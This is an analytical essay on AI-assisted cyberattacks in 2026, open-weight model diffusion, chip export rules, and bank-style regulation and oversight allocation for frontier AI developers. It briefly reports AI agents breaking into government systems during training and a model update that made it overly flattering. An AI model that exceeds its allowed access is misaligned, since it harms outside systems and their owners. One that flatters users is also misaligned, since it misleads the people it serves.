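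These numbers are good evidence that breaches rose sharply, but they don't show why. Nippon.com says AI probably played a part in many of them, without estimating how many. The reports also count victims rather than attacks. When hackers break into a cloud company, many of its customers may have to file reports, so the 830 reports could come from far fewer break-ins.

The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), has the broadest scope and the fewest numbers. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) It describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI drew on its own investigations and victims' reports, and the warning explains how to recognize the attackers' tools, so the link to AI is probably solid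 in those cases.

But the FBI did not identify the agencies attacked or the groups responsible (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI gave no count of incidents. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

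Other governments have attributed particular attacks to AI. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham blamed AI for a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that Canada's government blamed it for attacks on its digital infrastructure.

### Did attacks rise overall?

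Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance companies, and most reported far more break-ins in October, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Many put the increase at 30% to 100%. Cisco's incidents were more than double its 2026 average, and the consultancy Kroll's were 72% higher than in the previous October. On 29 October, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year.

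However, the security companies Sophos and Huntress recorded about as many incidents as a year earlier. Rapid7 recorded 41% more, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. Security companies also benefit when people worry about hacking, so they may exaggerate, although a company that is turning customers away has less need to. Break-ins probably did rise a lot in October, while the most damaging ones rose less.

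The hackers had trouble keeping up too. When one American company tried to pay a ransom, the gang said it was too busy and told the company to wait. AI had apparently sped up the break-ins more than the extortion that followed.

None of these figures measures how many attackers used open-weight models rather than resold access to closed ones. The split matters to whether a few firms dominate, because a closed model's developer can still find and block the accounts that resellers use. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike has said that the company is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and that even older open models such as DeepSeek's can be powerful hacking tools for skilled attackers (Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

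### From a few firms to everyone in a few months

The best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months on average in Mozilla's ranking, and Epoch AI estimates that they lag by six to seven months at hacking. So if only two or three firms have a dangerous capability in December, anyone with the right hardware will probably have it by the following summer.

On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If both models are closed and the lag between closed and open-weight models stays the same, an open-weight model should be able to solve the same test by about June or July 2027.

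The leading developers' choices matter a great deal until an open-weight model can do the same things as theirs. They can have their models refuse dangerous requests, and they can let defenders use a model before the public, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to selected organizations. Once an open-weight model catches up, refusals stop only attackers who don't switch to it. The US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but no government could withdraw an open model from everyone who had downloaded it.

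The measured lag may be a poor guide to when attackers gain a capability. Many attackers use older models, which would make the delay longer. But a model can become more dangerous after its release if someone builds a better program for running it, and this seems to be part of what happened in the autumn.

### The most optimistic developer decides

How soon a capability becomes public also depends on how many developers could release it. When any member of a group can act alone, whether the group acts depends on its most optimistic member. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely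 known.

Suppose that releasing a certain open-weight model would do $1 billion more harm than good. Five developers each have such a model, and each estimates the net benefit of releasing it. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, and each developer releases its model if its own estimate is positive. A single developer would have to be too optimistic by more than one standard deviation, which has a probability of 15.9%. The chance that at least one of the five releases its model is

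1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵ ≈ 58%

With twenty developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead with the release is 97%. The formula is the same as for a catastrophe that any one firm can cause, but here nobody is careless or malicious. The highest of five estimates is on average $1.16 billion too high, so the most optimistic of five developers typically expects a benefit of about $160 million from a release that does $1 billion of net harm.

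Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The developers could share what they know or defer to the group. In this example, a majority vote would lead to a release only 3% of the time, and averaging the five estimates would do so about 1% of the time. A developer that can't consult the others can set itself a higher bar for release. If each of the five released its model only when it expected a benefit of more than about $825 million, the chance of a release would fall to 16%, the same as with one developer.

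The release of ARTEX, the hacking tool at the center of the FBI's warning, proved hard to undo. It came out in July as free software for testing security, and hackers were abusing it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 publicly visible installations between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the installations belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

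But the curse may not be the main reason developers release risky models. The argument assumes they all want the same thing and differ only in their estimates. In practice, a developer gains users and prestige from an open release while hacking victims elsewhere suffer much of the harm, and a more accurate estimate of the total harm wouldn't change that. Developers' errors are also unlikely to be independent. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance of a release would be 16% no matter how many developers there were.

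### Many attackers, few suppliers

However, many attackers may depend on models from a few developers. Suppose half of the fifty groups use one developer's models and the rest are split evenly among five other developers. Then h is 0.14 when calculated by attacker but 0.55 when calculated by developer. Few organizations train strong open-weight models, because training one takes a lot of chips and expertise. The most prominent of these organizations are Chinese.

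Even with a high h by developer, none of these companies has much control over the total. If DeepSeek stopped releasing its models, attackers could use Alibaba's or Z.ai's. Anyone hoping to slow all of these companies has to look at the inputs they share.

Several of them rely on closed models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it is unclear how much the exchanges improved their models. If the improvement was large, Anthropic could make open-weight models lag further behind closed ones by catching more fake accounts, and its decisions would affect the misuse of other companies' models.

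Chips are another shared dependence. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers have been able to rent them in data centers abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. If a few upstream decisions shape misuse by many attackers, this rule should delay new open-weight models.

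There is some early evidence that it might. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. That implies Moonshot now puts out a major release about every six months.

Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind the best closed model when it comes out. After six months without a successor, it is ten months behind, so its average lag is seven months. If the next model takes twelve months instead of six, the average lag is ten months, which would give defenders three more months.

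They would gain much less if other developers filled the gaps. Suppose four developers take turns, so that a new open model comes out every six weeks. The newest one would then lag by about 4.75 months on average, and by only 5.5 months if all four took twice as long between releases. The rule would add more delay than this if a chip shortage also made each new open model worse compared with the closed ones.

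The only evidence so far is a company's forecast of the effects of a complete loss of access. But the government may grant licenses, and Chinese-made chips could replace some of the rented ones. The rule also can't affect the models attackers already have, which were good enough for the autumn's attacks. It may slow the spread of the next dangerous capability, but that influence would belong mainly to the US government rather than to a frontier developer.

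### Better tools or weak systems?

The NCSC puts much of the blame on the victims' systems. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said attacks would increase "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because organizations had tolerated weaknesses for far too long. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap". *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) similarly concludes that AI helped hackers operate on a larger scale, but old systems and weak security remained key.

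*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Even these leading developers' models got in by basic means in most cases, such as reusing exposed credentials.

Harm depends on both the hackers' tools and the number of weak systems, and their effects multiply. Suppose 10,000 organizations have a known weakness, and hackers working by hand break into 5% of them in a year, or 500. If AI lets hackers reach 50%, there are 5,000 break-ins. The number would fall back to 500 if either nine in ten organizations fixed the weakness or hackers lost their AI tools. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the 5,000 break-ins the tools caused.

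Better and cheaper tools probably account for most of the increase since the summer. Many of the weaknesses had existed for years, so they can't explain a sudden rise by themselves. The many newly discovered flaws may also have contributed, since attackers can learn where to look from every published fix.

Nobody can take back the open models and hacking tools already in circulation, but organizations can still reduce harm by fixing their own systems, which they can do without anyone's permission. This is a reason to spend money on defense as well as on overseeing developers.

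Quick fixes can limit attacks. In October, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The fixes came out on 21 October, and governments in Europe took websites offline that day. By 26 October there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The leading developers' models helped researchers find the flaws before criminals made wide use of them.

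Most organizations can't respond to every flaw this quickly, though. Horne said that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had more than a thousand fixes in one month. Johnson reports that installing so many updates in a hurry can cause outages. Attackers can let an AI agent try one weakness after another and lose little when it fails, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems unsupervised risks shutting them down. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, therefore expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

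## Rules that single out the largest banks and the largest AI developers

Since 2011, international regulators have published a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy, and those banks must follow stricter rules than others. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that similarly single out large AI developers or the models they train. Economists have studied the effects of the bank list for years, but the oldest of these AI rules has applied only since August 2025.

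### How regulators score a bank

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that advises the major economies on financial regulation, updates the list every November. It uses a scoring method from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* describes five categories, each worth a fifth of the score.

| Category | What regulators measure | Why it matters |
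|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Other banks cannot quickly take over the business of a very large one |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, securities issued | Losses spread to those firms |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting, trading | Customers may have nowhere else to go |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading | Closing the bank takes longer and costs more |
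| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | Several governments have to coordinate |

For each measure, regulators calculate the bank's share of the total for a sample of banks that includes the world's 75 largest. They average the shares and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's size, 2% of its interconnectedness, 5% of its substitutability, 1% of its complexity and 4% of its cross-border activity scores

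(3% + 2% + 5% + 1% + 4%) ÷ 5 × 10,000 = 300 points

The cutoff for the list is 130 points. Regulators sort banks above it into "buckets" 100 points wide, with stricter requirements for higher buckets. This bank would be in the second bucket.

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do. By design, it excludes how likely the bank is to fail, so two banks with the same business get the same score even if one is reckless. Supervisors can override the result only in exceptional cases, and only because of how much damage a failure would do.

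The Committee also caps the points a bank can get for being hard to replace at 500. It added the cap in 2013 after finding that this category influenced the scores of banks that dominate payments and the safekeeping of assets more than intended. A bank that provided 20% of all these services would get 500 points for them instead of 2,000.

The latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks (Yicai Global, *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket, the third has five banks, the second seven and the first sixteen, while the fifth is empty. Only two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up one, which raises its capital surcharge to 2%, and Japan's MUFG moved down one, which lowers its surcharge to 1% (Walker, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, 2026).

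Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and lenders lose anything. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $1 trillion of these assets and a 2% surcharge needs an extra $20 billion of capital. Banks have about fourteen months to comply with an increase, which gives BNP Paribas until January 2028.

The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) describes three other requirements. Listed banks must be able to absorb further losses if they fail, largely through debt that authorities can write off or turn into shares. They must plan with regulators for their own failure. Supervisors also expect them to meet higher standards for risk management, data and internal controls.

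### Did the list make banks safer?

Listed banks became smaller and better capitalized relative to their rivals. Violon, Durant and Toader (2020), in *The Impact of the Designation of Global Systemically Important Banks*, studied 97 large banks from 22 countries. Banks that were listed at some point increased their assets by 10.3% a year from 2005 to 2011, but by only 0.5% a year from 2012 to 2016. Growth at the other banks slowed less, from 12.6% to 8.5%. The listed banks also caught up somewhat in capital, and the study found no harm to their lending.

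It is less clear whether the rules ended the belief that governments will rescue the biggest banks. That belief works as a subsidy, because investors accept a lower return from a bank they think is too big to fail. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), published in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, estimates the subsidy from share prices. It fell from 2.37% of a bank's equity a year just before the reforms to 1.37% afterward. But it had been 1.57% before the 2008 crisis, so the reforms may have done little more than undo the increase that the crisis caused. The article says its results cannot establish that the reforms caused the fall.

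The list itself may have added to the problem, because investors seem to have treated it as confirmation of which banks governments would save. Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, looked at how the share prices of 300 banks reacted to twelve announcements. The new rules lowered the value of the banks they covered, but being named on the list partly offset the loss.

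This effect may have faded. Violon and colleagues found that listed banks kept their advantage in borrowing costs, but *Systemic at Home* (Deen and Dimitrov, 2026) found no link between being listed and cheaper funding after accounting for banks' finances and home countries. The paper used the price of insurance against a bank's default, which should reflect expected rescues more directly than deposit interest rates do. It still found a too-big-to-fail premium in Europe, so investors apparently expect rescues for reasons other than the list.

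Banks also seem to adjust to what regulators measure. *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk* (Migueis and Peirce, 2025) found limited evidence that banks close to the next surcharge bucket slowed the growth of some activities that count toward their score, such as underwriting and borrowing from other financial firms. This may have lowered the risk, or the activities may have moved to companies that regulators don't score.

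In its own evaluation, the FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and benefited society overall, though gaps remained. *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, a critique of the draft evaluation, argued that the FSB had taken too narrow a view of capital. A well-capitalized bank doesn't have to sell assets in a hurry after a loss, which protects other banks too.

The biggest test so far came in 2023, when Credit Suisse failed while on the list. The official plan was for investors who held debt designed for this purpose to pay for the rescue. Swiss authorities instead arranged a takeover by UBS with state support. The FSB maintains that the plan was workable, but the authorities' reluctance to use it is a bad sign for the next failure. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) adds that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank that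 year showed that banks outside the list can also endanger the system.

So the stricter rules probably made the listed banks less likely to fail, and did less to convince anyone that governments would let them.

### The case for regulating the company

Lawmakers have mostly argued about whether to regulate AI models or the ways people use them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating frontier AI companies instead. Its sample rules would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The paper doesn't settle what the rules should require, which could range from publishing safety information to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants.

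They compare AI with banking and medicines. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by mismanaging it, so regulators supervise the bank. AI is closer to banking because a developer can change a model after releasing it. For example, OpenAI made GPT-4o overly flattering almost a year after its release.

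Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's secret training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might have one model that is good at acting on its own but knows little biology, and a weaker one that knows how to make a pathogen. The two could be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. Rules about individual models could miss all of these cases. Rules that applied only when a model is released would also handle break-ins during training poorly, like those by OpenAI's agents.

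A company is also easier to define than a model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report on every "new model" has to define how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals and before any major decision that could make their systems much more capable or dangerous. This avoids having to define a new model but still relies on the developer to judge which decisions are major. OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update too subtle to announce, so it would be unlikely to have reported it as a major decision.

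Regulating uses of AI, by contrast, covers too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill that would have required risk plans from companies that use AI in "consequential" decisions such as hiring. As written, it might have required an employer to assess the impact of posting a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post.

### Small firms and the spending test

A developer might try to escape a spending limit by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried, because courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labor and bankruptcy law. A sham split would also be easy to spot, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

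The more serious objection is that small firms can become dangerous. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, the company with the biggest budget would be only one of many sources of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and argue that the largest developers would still need special rules because new dangers will appear at those companies first.

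The autumn's cyberattacks suggest that this problem already exists, at least for hacking. For biological weapons or loss of control, the leading developers' models are still the most worrying, although open-weight models are only months behind.

Spending is also a poor measure of risk among firms with the same goal. Suppose the cost of training a model with a given dangerous ability falls by two-thirds a year. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years, so a firm could build one while spending far less than the limit. Companies that spend $1 billion on harmless chatbots would still have to comply.

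A spending test can favor careless firms. Two developers might each spend $900 million making their models more capable, and one might spend another $150 million training its models to behave safely. If the safety training counts as development, only the more careful firm exceeds the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that every test is imperfect and that a high spending threshold at least exempts start-ups. That is a good reason to use spending to choose which companies to examine first, but a company below the threshold isn't necessarily safe.

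### California, New York and the European Union

By August 2026, three US states had passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025.

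| Law | Trigger | Who has to comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and group revenue above $500 million a year | The largest developers; smaller developers of such models have lighter duties | Publish and follow a safety plan, report on new models, tell the state about risks from internal use, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
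| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same | The largest developers | Publish and follow a safety plan, report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Any company offering such a model in the EU, whatever its revenue | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft, report serious incidents |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 H100s need about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations and three days to reach 10²⁵. The EU's lower threshold therefore covers many models that the two states' thresholds don't.

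The state laws combine a test of the model with a test of the company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a sensible intermediate step. But revenue has some of the same weaknesses as spending. California counts all of a corporate group's revenue, not just what it earns from AI, so Meituan would meet the revenue threshold from food deliveries alone. A start-up that gives away a more dangerous model might fall below the threshold.

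New York's law also borrows from financial regulation by putting the new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

The EU law is more flexible about the threshold. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify a model below it as a systemic risk. In deciding, the Commission can consider the model's abilities and how many people and businesses use it.

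ARI proposes a federal law for developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the state laws, this law would set minimum standards for the safety plans and have government examiners check them. Officials could stop a dangerous model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Under this law, the government would have had to defend the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in court within days.

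### Why training compute says less about danger than it used to

When legislators first proposed these thresholds, a model's abilities depended mostly on pretraining. That stage used about 99% of the training compute, so the number of operations was a reasonable guide to how capable the model would be.

A common estimate of the operations needed for pretraining is 6 × the number of parameters the model uses for each token × the number of tokens it learns from. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out as

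6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek then trained this model further to produce R1, which unsettled the industry in January 2025.

R1 followed o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates from 2025 that training after pretraining had grown to 10–20% of total training compute. This later training can add a lot of ability with relatively few operations, especially in mathematics and programming. The small o1-mini beat many larger models at programming, and its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

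Models like these also improve when they have more computing power at the time of use. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a way into a computer system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Training compute is the same in both cases. In practice the attempts would fail for some of the same reasons, so the gain would be smaller. But this approach suits hacking because the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. Similarly, small models working in parallel can do things that none of them could do alone.

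Even counting the operations has become difficult. Developers often use one model to write training material for another. The EU includes the computing power used to produce that material in the new model's total, whereas California's definition mentions only the original training and later modifications. Neither counts the operations used to train the older model, although many of the new model's abilities may come from it. It is also unclear how to treat failed training runs, or models that keep learning while people use them.

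ARI recommends that regulators adjust the threshold as technology changes, but lowering it would catch more harmless models as well as more dangerous ones. ARI hopes eventually to replace the compute threshold with a test of what models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers might then avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Regulators could reduce this problem by testing the models themselves.

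A test based on the company avoids most of these questions, because it doesn't matter how OpenAI divides its computing power between training and use. But neither kind of test measures the computing power of an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it a thousand times.

### What six companies promised the White House

The US government has also made arrangements with individual companies. *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and several technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls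 are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

The six are the five American developers with the most computing power and the main supplier of their chips. They do not include Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the data centers, or any Chinese developer. The accord is closer to the bank list than the state laws are, because it names the companies. But the FSB applies a published formula that any bank can use to calculate its own score, while the accord covers the companies that signed it.

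The government also tests some models before the public can use them. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Under the order, this is not a license, but as Conner argues, the government has treated it much like one. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Developers therefore can't know in advance what would make the government object.

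Testing before release would also have missed several of the problems of 2025 and 2026. GPT-4o's flattery came from an update to a model already in use, and the damage from Grok came largely from a feature of X. OpenAI's agents got into Australian government systems during the company's own training and testing.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a developer can see some of this earlier. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports, as it could with METR's earlier review of its risk report, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

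OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has an agreed area of work and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

The right to redact affects whether outsiders can check an assessment. After Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of its October research, they could read METR's conclusion but could not judge it for themselves.

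The comparison with bank examiners is also only partly right. An examiner works for the government, has a legal right to see the bank's records and can require changes to its practices, but usually keeps the findings confidential. METR can tell the public what it thinks but can't make Anthropic do anything, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. ARI's proposal would give AI examiners the legal standing METR lacks by creating a government team modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks.

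### What the AI rules measure

The AI rules mainly measure size, which is one of the five criteria used for banks. California and New York use revenue, and the EU can use the number of users when it adds a model below its compute threshold. Training compute is also partly a measure of size, but it is meant to estimate a model's capabilities, which have no real equivalent in the bank score.

The AI rules hardly measure interconnectedness. The EU comes closest by presuming that a model has a large impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That count doesn't distinguish between businesses that use the model for minor writing tasks and those that use it to approve payments.

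None of the three laws uses substitutability to decide which developers to cover, although it largely determined how much damage the Fable 5 withdrawal did. Regulators could assess it by asking developers' biggest customers how long they would need to switch and whether they had practiced switching. The laws also don't consider how complicated a developer would be to shut down or how many countries depend on it.

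The duties also differ. Banks must hold money to cover their losses and plan for their own failure. The AI laws mostly require developers to test, document and report. They don't require developers to set money aside for the people they harm, or to plan how customers would cope if a model suddenly became unavailable.

A rough bank-style score for an AI developer is the average of its shares of compute use, generative AI revenue and assistant users, following the Basel Committee's method. On the most comparable figures from late 2025 to August 2026, OpenAI had 10.9%, 20% and 46%, which gives about 2,560 points. Anthropic had 7.4%, 32.5% and 10.3%, which gives about 1,670. JPMorgan Chase is in the bucket for scores from 430 to 529. The gap means that OpenAI dominates its industry far more than JPMorgan dominates banking. It doesn't mean that OpenAI is a bigger danger to the world, because the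 AI industry is much smaller than banking.

SpaceXAI would score much lower than either, with under 4% of compute and less than 5% of assistant users, yet Grok produced one of the worst episodes of the year. A score that ignores carelessness would have the same weakness for AI as for banks. But banks that aren't on the list still have to hold capital and submit to inspections, whereas small AI developers face few comparable checks.

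## Dividing oversight between the largest developers and everyone else

Governments should put each extra inspector or dollar of oversight where it will prevent the most harm, which could be at a small developer, at a company that uses AI, or at a hospital that hackers might attack. This is true even if a few developers cause most of the harm from AI, because a government can't tell from a firm's share of the harm how much of that harm inspectors can prevent.

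### What the next unit of effort prevents

Suppose the largest developers cause 60 units of expected harm a year and everyone else causes 40. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If a regulator spends a units of effort on the large developers and b on everyone else, the harm that remains is

60 × exp(−0.1a) + 40 × exp(−0.02b)

Each unit of effort removes about 10% of the remaining harm at the large developers but only 2% elsewhere, perhaps because five companies are easier to inspect than thousands.

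The first unit of oversight prevents 5.7 units of harm if the regulator devotes it to the large developers, and 0.8 if it goes to everyone else. Each additional unit prevents less harm. The twentieth unit devoted to the large developers prevents 0.85, and the twenty-first would prevent 0.77, slightly less than the first unit devoted to everyone else. So a regulator with 20 units should devote them all to the large developers. With 40, it should devote about 23.5 to them and 16.5 to everyone else, which means most of the additional 20 goes to everyone else.

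According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the risk-management standard ISO 31000 has a simpler rule, that effort should be proportional to expected harm. Here that means splitting effort 60:40, whatever the budget.

| Total effort | Best split (large developers / everyone else) | Harm left with the best split | Harm left with a 60:40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 / 0 | 48.1 | 52.2 |
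| 40 | 23.5 / 16.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| 100 | 33.5 / 66.5 | 12.7 | 18.1 |

The proportional rule spends too little on the large developers when the budget is small and too much when it is big. With a budget of 40 units, the rule is almost perfect, but only by coincidence.

If each unit of effort removed only 1% of the large developers' harm rather than 10%, the regulator should start with everyone else instead. The first unit would prevent 0.8% of total harm there, compared with 0.6% at the large developers. With 20 units, the regulator should spend about 16 on everyone else, even though the large developers still cause 60% of the harm. The rate could be that low for scams, since scammers can easily switch models.

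The method dates back to Koopman's *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953), which showed how to divide limited effort between two related tasks. De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) extended the theory because the exponential formula, which made the problem easy to solve, didn't suit every application. That formula may not suit AI oversight either, since it makes the first unit of effort the most useful. Suppose the first 10 units devoted to everyone else prevented nothing, because the regulator had to find the small developers before it could inspect them. With 40 units of effort in total, devoting 18 to everyone else would leave 40.7 units of harm, devoting none would leave 41.1, and devoting 5 would leave more than either.

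Nobody has measured these rates for AI, but economists have measured similar ones for workplace safety. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a program in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (9%) over five years. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. It could have done nearly as well by inspecting those with the most expected injuries.

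The second result supports concentrating on the biggest sources of harm, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the economists used machine learning to predict injuries, and regulators have far less data about AI developers than about workplaces. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) warns that a bad past record, which OSHA tends to rely on, doesn't mean a workplace is the most dangerous one today. Second, making one factory safer doesn't usually move injuries to another, but misuse can move from one AI model to another. Concentrating on the biggest sources is therefore more likely to work for developers' own mistakes than for misuse.

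### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of its 272 experts completed all of them. The experts considered 24 risks, though for most questions each expert rated only the risks they knew about. They rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it, both on scales of 1 to 5.

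For most risks, developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies, such as regulators, had median responsibility scores of 4 or 5. The most vulnerable groups were AI users and people affected by others' use of AI, with median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5. Companies that provide computing power and data were among the least vulnerable.

These ratings are weak evidence about where oversight works best. The study's definition of responsibility combined who should act, who can act and who contributes to the harm, and experts gave one score for all three. An expert who thinks OpenAI should pay for the damage from scams could give it a 5 without believing that OpenAI can stop the scams. The study didn't cover which measures would work or what they would cost.

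Experts in the study did estimate how much "pragmatic" measures in general would help. On average, they put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe (such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years at 21.5% without new measures and 12% with them. The estimates fell most for risks that started high, but we can't tell from the study whether those risks are easier to reduce or had further to fall. The participants were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, so they may worry more than other experts.

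### The case for spending the effort downstream

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defenses against misuse should be "downstream" of AI models, in the places where attackers try to do damage. Their reason is that the text of a request often doesn't show whether it is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal a password, and a model that refuses all such requests also fails the shoe seller. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the theft whichever model wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen orders for dangerous materials.

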